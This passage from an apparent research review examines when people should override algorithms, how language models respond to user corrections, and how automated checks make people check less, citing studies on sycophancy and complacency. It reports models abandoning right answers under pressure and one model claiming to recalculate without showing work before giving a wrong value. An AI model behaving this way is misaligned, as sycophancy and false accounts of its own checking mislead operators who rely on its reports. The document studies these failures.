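These figures suggest that about half of the players' overrides were right. Players would have been correct 76% of the time if they had always followed the first version. They rejected about a fifth of its recommendations and were correct 76.2% of the time, so their right and wrong overrides almost exactly cancelled out.

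No algorithm in the game could exceed 76% on its own. With the second version, players reached 81.6% while rejecting 25.6% of recommendations, so their correct overrides must have exceeded their incorrect ones by at least 5.6 percentage points, which means at least 61% of the overrides were right. Players of both versions came from the same pool and had the same private information. The difference was that the second version made more errors that players could recognize.

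In the filter job, a comparable assistant would give its best advice on the tightening torque, which the technician can't judge, and she would need to overrule it about the gauge. Building one would be much harder than building the game, where the researchers knew exactly what information the player and the algorithm each had. Players also had to understand the algorithm. The benefits were clear only among those who answered every question about their algorithm correctly, and 376 of the 961 who received recommendations got at least one wrong.

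### Combined results across studies

The hiring game is unusual, because people working with an algorithm often do worse than the algorithm would alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) of 53 articles that measured how well people did alone, how well the algorithm did alone and how well the two did together. The combination did best in only 16.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

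The meta-analysis uses a demanding standard. If people get 70% of decisions right alone, an AI gets 80%, and together they get 77%, it counts the result as a loss because the AI did better alone, even though the people improved by 7 points. An employer who could let the AI decide alone should care about the 3 points lost. A hospital that needs a nurse to hold the probe doesn't have that option, so it would care more about the 7 points gained.

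The field evidence also fits this pattern. The Wisconsin judge was more accurate than the PSA on two of three outcomes, and the judge's overrides helped on those two. Merchants selling mature car parts were probably less accurate than the tool, and their overrides hurt. To override an algorithm well, a person needs to be more accurate than it in the cases she chooses to override, though not necessarily overall.

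Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review updates the evidence from courts, though no newer synthesis covers all the same ground. It finds that judges often override risk scores and that there is little evidence about when this improves decisions. The scores have had modest effects at most. The review also finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too heavily, and in one sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, the recommendations' influence shrank over time. In the Berlin and chatbot experiments, by contrast, people often followed wrong guidance. Judges have experience and views of their own and don't depend on the score to tell them how to do the job.

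### Can human discretion make up for a flawed algorithm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that keep a person in charge of decisions made with an algorithm. The policies rely on this person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that people usually can't do this, citing evidence that they often accept bad recommendations and reject good ones.

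Green's second objection is that policies requiring human oversight let an agency defend a poor algorithm by saying it only advises, and shift the blame to the official who had the final say when something goes wrong. He would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would be able to review the agency's case.

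In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted reoffending more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. On balance, the changes they made to its predictions reduced accuracy.

The child-protection trial is the best evidence that overriding an algorithm can help. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, and that the workers' discretion prevented this. The score in turn seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black children, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

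In the Zalando experiments, some overrides helped and others hurt, and the company could tell many of the good ones from the bad. Poor average performance is therefore a weak argument against discretion in general, because half of the overrides may still be useful.

Green could accept all of this, because he asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting, and the child-protection trial is that kind of evidence. The Wisconsin trial partly supports him. The judge's overrides kept the PSA from doing harm, but the judge was just as accurate without it. If an expert has to ignore an algorithm's mistakes and doesn't make better decisions with it, it is hard to see why the court should use it.

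His argument needs some adjustment for guided procedures, because a technician can always refuse an instruction, while a government can choose whether an official may overrule a score. But the worry about blame applies almost unchanged. A company could sell an assistant that sometimes gives the wrong torque, then blame the technician because she was free to disagree, even if she was a novice.

### Overrides in medical procedures

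There is much less evidence on overrides during physical work. In *Pilot clinical evaluation of artificial intelligence–driven guiding catheter simulation*, Yoshinaga, Higami and colleagues (2026) studied operations at a Japanese hospital to open narrowed heart arteries. The doctor threads a thin tube, called a guiding catheter, to the opening of the artery and passes other devices through the tube. A tube of the wrong shape may not sit firmly, and the doctor may have to swap it for another.

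Before the operation, the AI analysed a scan of the patient's heart and recommended a type and size of catheter, along with alternatives. Doctors could accept or override the recommendation. In 55 operations planned with the AI, their final choice was its first recommendation in 35 (63.6%), one of its alternatives in 15 (27.3%), and a different catheter in five (9.1%).

Operations with the AI took 68.5 minutes on average, compared with 91.8 minutes for 55 operations without it. Yoshinaga and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit differed between doctors who followed the first recommendation and those who partly departed from it. This suggests that doctors can adapt the advice without losing its value, but with so few operations, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. A doctor who takes the AI's second suggestion is also still largely following the AI. Doctors fully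 departed from its advice only five times, which is too few to show whether they override it well.

The benefit is also uncertain. The hospital didn't assign patients at random, and the difference in total time was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and months. Two other benefits remained after the adjustment. Doctors got the catheter into position faster, and it caused problems in fewer operations (3.6% against 16.4%). The paper lists as a limitation that the researchers didn't measure adherence case by case, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages it gives for adherence. One of its authors co-founded the company that makes the software.

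This was a physical procedure, but the AI gave its advice before it began. The doctor made one choice, with time to think, and didn't have to dispute an instruction while a catheter was already in the patient's artery.

Software that marks anatomy on the surgeon's video screen during keyhole gallbladder surgery comes closer to live guidance. It is meant mainly to prevent bile duct injuries. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reviewed 39 reports on such systems. The studies that used them in real operations were small and reported surgeons' overrides inconsistently. None of these studies compared clinical outcomes between patients or surgical teams randomly assigned to operations with or without the AI, and none of the 39 reports showed a benefit to patients.

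Nobody knows how often surgeons who disregard these markings are right, and there are reasons to expect mistakes from both the surgeons and the software. The review cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion, typically one in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the smaller duct they meant to cut. A surgeon under that illusion would feel confident while overriding a correct warning. But the software can also be badly wrong. In one test, a detector reported the main bile duct in 25 of 31 video clips that didn't show it, so a surgeon would have good reason to ignore that detector often.

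Researchers could learn more by running the software during operations without showing surgeons its predictions. Cosma and colleagues describe a system that ran this way in three cases. Comparing the predictions with what the surgeon did would show how often the two disagree, and experts could review the video to judge which was right. This method wouldn't show what surgeons do when they can see the advice, which may change their minds.

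### Why the results may not carry over to step-by-step work

The argument that people can improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks probably applies to guided procedures better than any of the numbers do. An operator often has evidence that the assistant lacks, just as the social workers knew what the caller had reported. But the people in the field studies were mostly professionals with their own views, and Zalando's managers chose which few products to reprice. Many people who use a guided procedure are novices, and they have to decide whether to follow each instruction even when they know nothing about it.

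Rejecting an instruction also leaves more room for error, because the technician still has to choose another action, whereas a judge who decides against bail has already decided on release. But her mistakes may do less harm. Under the break-even condition given earlier, if 80% of replacement actions work and every false override ruins the step, about 56% of her overrides must be valid for overriding to improve results on balance. If nine in ten false overrides do no harm, 11% is enough, so she could be wrong most of the time and still improve the results.

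Guided procedures also differ from pricing because their steps depend on each other. If a Zalando manager sets a bad price, the software can calculate a new one the following week, and the mistake doesn't distort its demand estimates for other coats. In a guided procedure, one skipped step can make several later instructions wrong, and so can a valid override that the assistant doesn't register.

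The most promising difference is that an operator can often see the result of a step within seconds. Players in the hiring game never found out whether their decisions were correct, and a judge may wait months to learn whether someone came back to court. If the operator overrides the assistant and the pressure drops as she expected, she has evidence that she was right. Over many steps, this feedback could teach her where the assistant tends to go wrong and where she does. None of these studies tested whether people learn this.

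However, the feedback is incomplete, for the same reason that bail decisions are hard to assess. When the technician refuses to unscrew the housing, she never sees what would have happened if she had. If nothing goes wrong afterwards, she may credit her own caution, even if the housing was safe to unscrew. Someone who refuses often could come to believe that she is usually right, because her refusals keep her from finding out when the assistant was right. Checking the valve before deciding would avoid this, because she would learn whether she or the assistant was right.

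## What does an AI do when the operator says it is wrong?

An override takes effect as soon as the operator acts, but a correction takes effect only if the model acts on it. The value of a correction therefore depends on whether the model accepts valid objections and rejects false ones.

The gain formula needs two more terms to cover this. Let *a* be the chance that the model accepts a valid correction, and *b* the chance that it accepts a false one:

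gain = *e·h·a·r* − (1 − *e*)·*f·b*

As before, *e* is the share of instructions that are wrong, *h* is the chance that the operator objects to a wrong instruction, *f* is the chance that the operator objects to a right one, and *r* is the chance that the revised instruction is right. The formula assumes that the operator always follows the model's final answer and that every false correction the model accepts ruins the step.

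In the worked example, 2% of instructions are wrong, *h* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05. If the model accepts 90% of the operator's valid corrections and 10% of her false ones, the gain is +0.004 per step. If it accepts 60% of the false ones instead, the gain is −0.021. She would complete all 20 steps about 72% of the time with the first model and 44% with the second, compared with 67% if she never objected.

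Accepting every objection gives the same result as overriding, a loss of 0.039 per step, and accepting none gives a gain of zero. If the model accepts only some objections, corrections help only when *b/a* is below *e·h·r* / ((1 − *e*)·*f*). At a 2% error rate this limit is about 0.2, so the model must be at least five times as likely to accept a valid correction as a false one. The limit is this strict because only about one in five of the operator's objections is valid. At a 10% error rate the limit rises above 1, so corrections help even if the model accepts every objection.

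The software also has to recognise when a remark is an objection. The live agent in *FLUID* sorts the user's remarks into those that need a response and those that don't, such as narration and progress reports. This prevents needless interruptions, but software of this kind could mistake "The gauge is still at two bar" for a progress report, and every objection it misses lowers *a*.

### What a flip rate hides

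Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Researchers have mostly studied it with questions typed into chatbots. The measurements below all come from such tests or from simulated conversations, and none comes from a guided procedure.

In an early test, the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten models "Are you sure?" after they had answered. The models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced such behaviour partly to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people also tend to prefer and trust sycophantic models. A developer who trains on user ratings may therefore strengthen this tendency.

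However, a single flip rate mixes *a* and *b*. *SycEval*, a test of older models such as ChatGPT-4o, counted 58% of cases as sycophantic, but the model moved to a right answer in 44% of cases and to a wrong one in only 15%. In other tests, the user never gives a valid reason to change. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench for this. SYCON Bench measures whether a model keeps its position over five rounds of disagreement, so a model that nobody could correct would get a perfect score.

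Newer studies measure the two rates separately. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) gave seven widely used assistants both correct and incorrect suggestions, and found that a model that was willing to update did not necessarily update selectively.

### Models that recheck and models that give way

How a model responds to being told it is wrong depends heavily on how much it can write before settling on an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with the same objection, without giving evidence: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

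One of these models, Qwen3-4B, got 66% of the questions right at first. With replies limited to 96 tokens (about 70 words), it then corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, so its accuracy barely changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, which gave it room to work through the question again, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

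Long replies are awkward for an assistant in a headset. The median reply under the longer limit was 396 tokens, which would take about two minutes to read aloud. An assistant could reason silently and then speak one sentence, though this would add some delay. Lee switched off the Qwen models' separate thinking mode, so the study doesn't show whether silent reasoning works as well.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to separate the objection's effect from ordinary variation in the model's answers. Six of the models also did an arithmetic task in which they updated two counters over many rounds and said whether one of them had passed a threshold.

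Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies contained written calculations; after four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% did. About 85% to 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. In one case it had correctly traced 54 rounds, then announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value. A technician told that the assistant had rechecked a torque value would have no way of knowing whether it really had.

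The wording of the user's objection also matters. On moral questions, where Huang and Zhang assumed no right answer, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often after a contrary opinion and 22 points more often after a mild challenge. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection barely predicted susceptibility to the other. A developer who tests an assistant only with "Are you sure?" may therefore learn little about how it will respond to "I think the valve is open." Claude Opus 5's verdicts didn't measurably change under either kind of objection, but questions with no assumed right answer can't be used to tell firmness from stubbornness.

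An objection should work better with evidence than without it, and it often did in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). When the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, four small open models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers. When the researchers supplied a reference note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. They corrected only 40% to 56% when the same note was worded as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think". An assistant might likewise give less weight to a pressure reading that the technician reads out than to the same reading from a sensor.

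### Putting the measured rates into the formula

The table below applies some of these rates to the operator from the worked example. The tests recorded whether the model's final answer was right, so the second column gives *a·r* directly. For Ma and colleagues' models, that column uses the evidence that the user stated. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 come from arithmetic problems in which Huang and Zhang wrote the working in the model's place, sometimes with a deliberate error.

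| Model and test | Wrong answers put right (*a·r*) | Right answers abandoned (*b*) | Gain if 2% of instructions are wrong | Gain if 10% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Ma and colleagues) | 54% | 71% | −0.028 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B (Ma and colleagues) | 45% | 50% | −0.019 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | 40% | 17% | −0.004 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3-4B, short replies (Lee) | 12% | 8% | −0.003 | +0.004 |
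| Qwen3-4B, long replies (Lee) | 43% | 14% | −0.001 | +0.020 |
| Sonnet 4.6, written working (Huang and Zhang) | 57% | 6% | +0.004 | +0.032 |
| No model, operator simply overrides | 80% | 100% | −0.039 | +0.003 |

At a 2% error rate, objecting is better than following every instruction only with Sonnet 4.6. But with every model in the table, objecting does less harm than overriding, because each model rejects at least some false objections. At 10%, objecting helps with all of them, and with the more selective models it helps far more than overriding does. With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies, objecting starts to help at an error rate of about 2.6%, compared with 9.4% for overriding.

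These are rough translations. Apart from Sonnet 4.6, the models are much smaller than those a company would probably choose for the job, and the Sonnet result comes from just 21 problem settings. A model that is right 98% of the time might also defend its answers better than one that is right 66% of the time. Huang and Zhang found that on moral questions, objections had far more effect when the model started out undecided. But in Lee's test with long replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

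### Why making a model firmer can make it deaf

Training a model to stand its ground can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which the model kept a right answer under pressure. On one set of factual claims, it then gave way to pressure without evidence 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct itself when it received real evidence. Training on both skills at once reduced the conflict without removing it. The researchers found that the parts of the network that drove the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

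Lee directly altered a model's internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, one such change stopped the model from abandoning right answers but also cut its correction of wrong answers from 14% to under 2%, and accuracy stayed the same.

Prompts run into the same problem. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), 23 open models answered questions and were then told that several other models unanimously disagreed. The strongest published prompt for resisting this pressure helped the models keep 8 percentage points more of their right answers on a general-knowledge test, but it also made them 15 points less likely to adopt a right answer when the other models were correct. Disagreement from other models isn't the same as an objection from a user, but in both cases the model must choose between its own answer and someone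 else's without other evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo partly avoided this trade-off by asking the models to reason step by step first. The models became 7 points better at resisting wrong answers and 10 points better at accepting right ones, but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves. On difficult science questions and factual recall, reasoning made them better at resisting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones, as the prompts had.

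Models were easiest to mislead about facts they couldn't derive. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 78% of their right answers if the answer was a number, compared with 60% if it was a person's name. A tightening torque is a number of this kind. An assistant can infer that a valve must be open if pressure keeps returning, but it can't infer what torque the manufacturer chose, so it needs the manual.

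### Talking the operator out of a valid objection

A stubborn model fails in the opposite way. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested small open models with six simulated peers. Gemma-2-9B corrected only 5% of its mistakes when the peers all gave the right answer, and it dropped 18% of its right answers when they were all wrong. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, correcting 98% of its mistakes and dropping 96% of its right answers. Neither model distinguished well between good and bad objections.

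A model's own written reasoning can also make its mistakes harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang put a full calculation containing one error into the conversation, challenges moved Sonnet 4.6 off the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when the conversation contained only the wrong result. The effect did not clearly hold on new problems, so it may depend on the conditions. Still, a procedural assistant keeps a similar record. If its log shows the valve closed at step 4 and the pressure bled off at step 6, it could use the log to argue, fluently but wrongly, that the technician must be mistaken.

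These studies had no operators in them, so they don't show whether an operator would then back down. The chatbot experiment described earlier gives some reason for concern, because people often found the justifications for bad advice persuasive.

How much an operator loses by deferring to a model that rarely accepts corrections depends on how much harm mistaken overrides do. Suppose that 10% of instructions are wrong, and the model accepts 20% of valid corrections and no false ones. Out of 1,000 instructions, the operator objects to 60 wrong ones, but the model accepts only 12 of those objections and puts about 10 instructions right. Overriding would put 48 right but spoil 45 good steps, so deferring is slightly better, with a net gain of 0.010 per instruction against 0.003. But if nine in ten mistaken overrides do no harm, overriding gains 0.044, and the operator loses most of that benefit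 by deferring.

The operator could protect herself by sometimes going ahead anyway. But if she does so half the time, whether or not she is right, *a* effectively rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.55, and the gain for the good model from the start of this section falls from +0.004 to −0.018. Persisting helps only if she does it mainly when she has good evidence, such as a gauge reading.

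### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should treat a user who disagrees. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier update, adds that developers and users can override most of the guidelines.

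Under a principle called "Seek the truth together", OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. The update also addressed flattery. As quoted by The Decoder, it aimed for models to behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

The chain of command ranks instructions, so it would let the maker of the filter assistant tell it never to skip a safety step just because the operator asks. But a correction is partly a claim about the machine. "The valve is still open" is true or false regardless of who says it, and the assistant can't find out which by checking whose instructions take priority.

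Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns against Claude being "obsequious" and says that helpfulness doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It asks Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example when an appropriately authorised person tells it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It distinguishes supporting oversight from "blind obedience" and from doing whatever an individual user says.

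Anthropic's passage on stopping is about keeping AI systems under human control in general, which isn't quite the technician's situation with the filter. But an assistant that stops when told to and remains free to disagree also suits her well.

Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. It wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Many of the trained assistants described earlier run on small open models from other developers, and neither document applies to those models.

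### Complying is different from agreeing

When the technician says "No, the valve is still open. Go back to step 4," she makes a claim and a request. The assistant can grant the request without accepting the claim. It might say, "I'll stop here. My record shows the valve closed, so I think step 4 is done, but we can go back and check."

An assistant can comply with an operator's objection without agreeing with it, that is, without changing its estimate of the procedure's state. Keeping compliance and agreement separate makes the assistant less likely to be sycophantic, agreeing because the operator wants something done, or stubborn, refusing to do it because it disagrees. The assistant can halt before deciding whether an objection is valid, because a pause takes only a minute at most steps. It can then take the time to work out its answer, which, on Lee's evidence, improves that answer.

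Separating halting from agreeing also keeps the record useful. If the assistant treats a halt as agreement and marks the valve as open when it is actually closed, it will base later instructions on that error. It would do better to log that the operator reports an open valve and the camera evidence suggests a closed one, and leave the question unresolved until something else settles it.

An assistant should limit how readily it complies. Stopping is usually safe, but doing something else instead may not be. If the technician asks for the next step while the housing is still under pressure, the assistant has reason to warn her before giving it. During a timed step, such as adding a chemical to growing bacteria, it should stop giving instructions and immediately tell her how the delay will affect the procedure. The system's designers should decide who has the final say if the technician and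 the assistant still disagree.

An assistant can also say that the operator is right without changing its answer. In Lee's test, another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. An operator who hears "You're right" followed by the same instruction may not realise that the assistant has kept its view, and may act on the concession and ignore the instruction.

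*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models object to false statements, in the five languages it examined, they tend to do so indirectly and mix in affirmation. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguity may leave their false beliefs uncorrected. Ambiguity could do more harm in a noisy workshop, where the operator hears a single sentence through an earpiece. "I still think the valve is closed" is better than "Good point, although the valve does appear to be closed".

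### Asking for an observation

The studies above suggest that checking the answer is better than either giving way or insisting. Models did best when they could check for themselves. A physical procedure usually offers something to check, and the operator is often the one who can check it.

Suppose the assistant tells the technician to unscrew the housing, and she answers, "No, the valve is still open." It replies, "Leave the housing on. My record shows the valve is closed. What does the gauge read?" She says, "Two bar."

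At a 2% error rate, her objection alone gives about a 20% chance that the instruction was wrong. That is too low for the assistant to adopt her view, but far too high a risk to take with a housing that may be under pressure. Suppose that at this point in the job the gauge shows pressure 95% of the time if the valve is open and 5% of the time if it is closed, because gauges fail and people bleed off pressure incompletely. Her reading of pressure is then 19 times as likely with the valve open as with it closed, which raises the chance that she is right from 20% to 82%. If she had read out zero, the chance would have fallen to about 1%.

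The assistant then asks her to turn the valve handle clockwise as far as it will go. This is safe whoever is right, because a closed valve won't turn any further. The handle moves half a turn, which shows that the valve wasn't fully closed and also closes it. The assistant marks step 4 as done, sends her back to step 6 to bleed off the pressure, and asks for the gauge reading again before it tells her to unscrew the housing.

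If the assistant accepted objections only when the gauge supported them, *a* would be 0.95 and *b* 0.05. The gain would be 0.007 per step, and the operator would complete all 20 steps about 76% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the time that checks take. But asking "What does the gauge read?" improves both rates at once, which training and prompts mostly failed to do.

Asking the operator for the number on the gauge makes her look at it and gives the assistant a value to compare with the procedure. When asked "Is the gauge showing pressure because the valve is open?", she may just repeat what she already believes. If the gauge is in the camera's view, the assistant should read it too, since someone who has misremembered the valve may also misread the gauge.

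A dispute about torque is harder to settle this way, because nothing on the machine will show who is right until the housing leaks. The assistant can ask her to read out the figure printed on the new housing or in the manufacturer's manual. If neither gives one, or if the mistake came from the manual, they have no independent evidence. The assistant should then tell her that it can't confirm the figure and suggest that she ask someone who has serviced the machine before she tightens the bolts.

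## Do automated checks make people check less?

Asking the technician what the gauge reads makes her look at it. An automated check can make her look less. For example, a green tick after the leak test at step 18 gives her a reason not to look for drips herself.

Looking less is sometimes sensible. Suppose 2% of steps go wrong, a one-minute look catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault takes five hours to repair. Without an automated check, each look saves an average of 4.8 minutes of repairs. With a check that already catches 90% of faults, each look saves only about half a minute, which is less time than it takes. If a missed fault took 20 hours to repair, a look would save nearly two minutes even with the check, and skipping it would be complacency, which means checking a machine's work less often than its error rate warrants. The person doing the procedure can rarely make this calculation,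 because a fault that the check misses may stay hidden until, for example, a housing leaks a week later.

### When a monitoring aid stays silent

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from a study of older automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple flight simulation. The students steered with a joystick, watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and the button to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

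The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed those six 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today. The aid also gave some false prompts, and students followed about 65% of them.

Skitka writes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, that students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They missed events even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, so telling operators a check's true error rate may not be enough to keep them watching.

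Despite these misses, students with the aid did slightly better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The 3% figure also overstates how dependable the unaided students were. On the six critical events, any button press counted as noticing, even a wrong one. On the 88 ordinary events, the unaided students pressed the right button only about 82% of the time.

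People with the aid may have missed so much because they looked at the gauges less often, moved their attention to other work, or felt that watching was no longer their job. The experiment offers little evidence that they moved their attention to other work, because they steered no better than the unaided students. It offers some evidence that they felt less responsible for watching, because students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). However, students who had stopped watching may have come up with that explanation afterwards.

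In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, all with the aid. They missed about 31% of the unannounced events on average. Having a partner made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt or telling people they must verify the aid's prompts. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the number of false prompts they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

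### Umpires who have to call first

Tennis umpires, who make one-off judgements, responded differently when automated review arrived in 2006. Officials still call a ball in or out without help, but a player can challenge the call, and Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, shows the whole stadium where the ball landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye recorded the ball's position but players couldn't yet challenge, so the researchers could measure how often officials were wrong before review was introduced.

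With review in place, officials called more close balls "in". For balls up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from a base of about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The overall error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

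The likely explanation is that being caught wrongly calling a ball out was worse for officials than being caught wrongly calling it in. A mistaken "in" call lets the rally continue, and reversing it usually settles the point. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision. During matches, officials also called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and this shift was larger than the opposite one after an overturned "in" call.

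The tournaments did not adopt review at random, which weakens the comparison. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they observed both with and without review, the shift shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

These officials had less opportunity to become complacent than the students. They had to make each call in public before any machine gave an answer, and they couldn't count on being corrected, since challenges fixed only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls. But a check on a guided procedure could shift people's errors in the same way. If an alarm sounds when a bolt is too loose but not when it is too tight, a technician who dislikes the alarm may start to overtighten.

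### The arithmetic of two layers

A fault gets through a two-layer system only if both the check and the person miss it. The chance of this is the check's miss rate multiplied by the share of the faults left by the check that the person also misses. In the table below, a person working alone misses 20% of faults.

| Faults the check misses | Remaining faults the person misses | Faults that get through |
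| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 70% | 28% |

If a person misses 20% of faults on her own, adding an automated check that misses 10% cuts the faults that get through to 2%, provided she stays as careful as before and her mistakes are unrelated to the check's. If she trusts the check and starts missing 60%, 6% get through. Her complacency triples the number of missed faults, but the check is still well worth having because she would miss 20% without it.

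A check that misses 40% is more dangerous. If the person beside it now misses 70%, then 28% of faults get through, which is worse than the 20% she would have missed alone. The pair does worse than the person alone whenever

*m* > *p* / *c*

where *p* is her miss rate when working alone, *c* is the check's miss rate, and *m* is the share of the remaining faults that she misses. For the weak check, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. For the good one it is 200%, which she can't reach. So a check that misses fewer faults than she did alone can't increase the total, however complacent she becomes, provided she acts on every rejection.

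But *c* has to cover every kind of fault she used to look for, including those the check doesn't test for. Suppose that half the faults in the filter job are leaks and half are other mistakes, such as fitting the wrong cartridge. A pressure check that misses only 5% of leaks still misses 52.5% of all faults. If the technician takes the green tick to mean that the whole job is fine and now misses 60% of the faults the check missed, about 32% of all faults get through, which is worse than without the check, even though it detects leaks very well.

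### Shared mistakes and false alarms

The 2% in the table is based on the assumption that the person and the check make unrelated mistakes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that Sorkin and Woods (1985) instead analysed a person and an automated monitor observing partly correlated channels. A fault that is hard for one to detect then tends to be hard for the other. For example, if the camera is on the technician's headset, neither she nor the software can see a twisted seal on the far side of the housing.

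If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of misses, the share of faults that get through is

*c·p* + ρ·√(*c*(1 − *c*)·*p*(1 − *p*))

With miss rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of one third raises the result from 2% to 6%, the same increase that complacency caused in the table. A company that found 6% of faults getting through couldn't tell from that figure alone whether its technicians had stopped looking or were looking carefully at the same view as the camera. Training might help in the first case, but in the second the technicians would need a different source of evidence, such as a pressure sensor.

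False alarms weaken the other assumption, that the person acts on every rejection. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 steps contain a fault, and the check catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of good steps. It raises 67 alarms, of which only 18 are real. If the technician tires of the false alarms and dismisses half of all alarms without looking, nine of the 18 real faults get through. She also misses 60% of the two faults the check didn't catch, so about half of all faults get through, far more than if she had worked alone.

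A less sensitive check might produce better results. If it catches only 80% of faults but rejects just 1% of good steps, it raises about 26 alarms, of which 16 are real. If the technician investigates every alarm, 12% of faults get through. Her response rates are assumed, but the example shows why a developer can't choose the best threshold from the check's accuracy alone.

### Checking without testing anything

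People can also miss faults while actively checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about when they stopped evaluating the AI's work. Many said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well for a while. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some chose to check less, while others noticed they were doing so only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

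The researchers then had 36 people do short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed a set of automated tests. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

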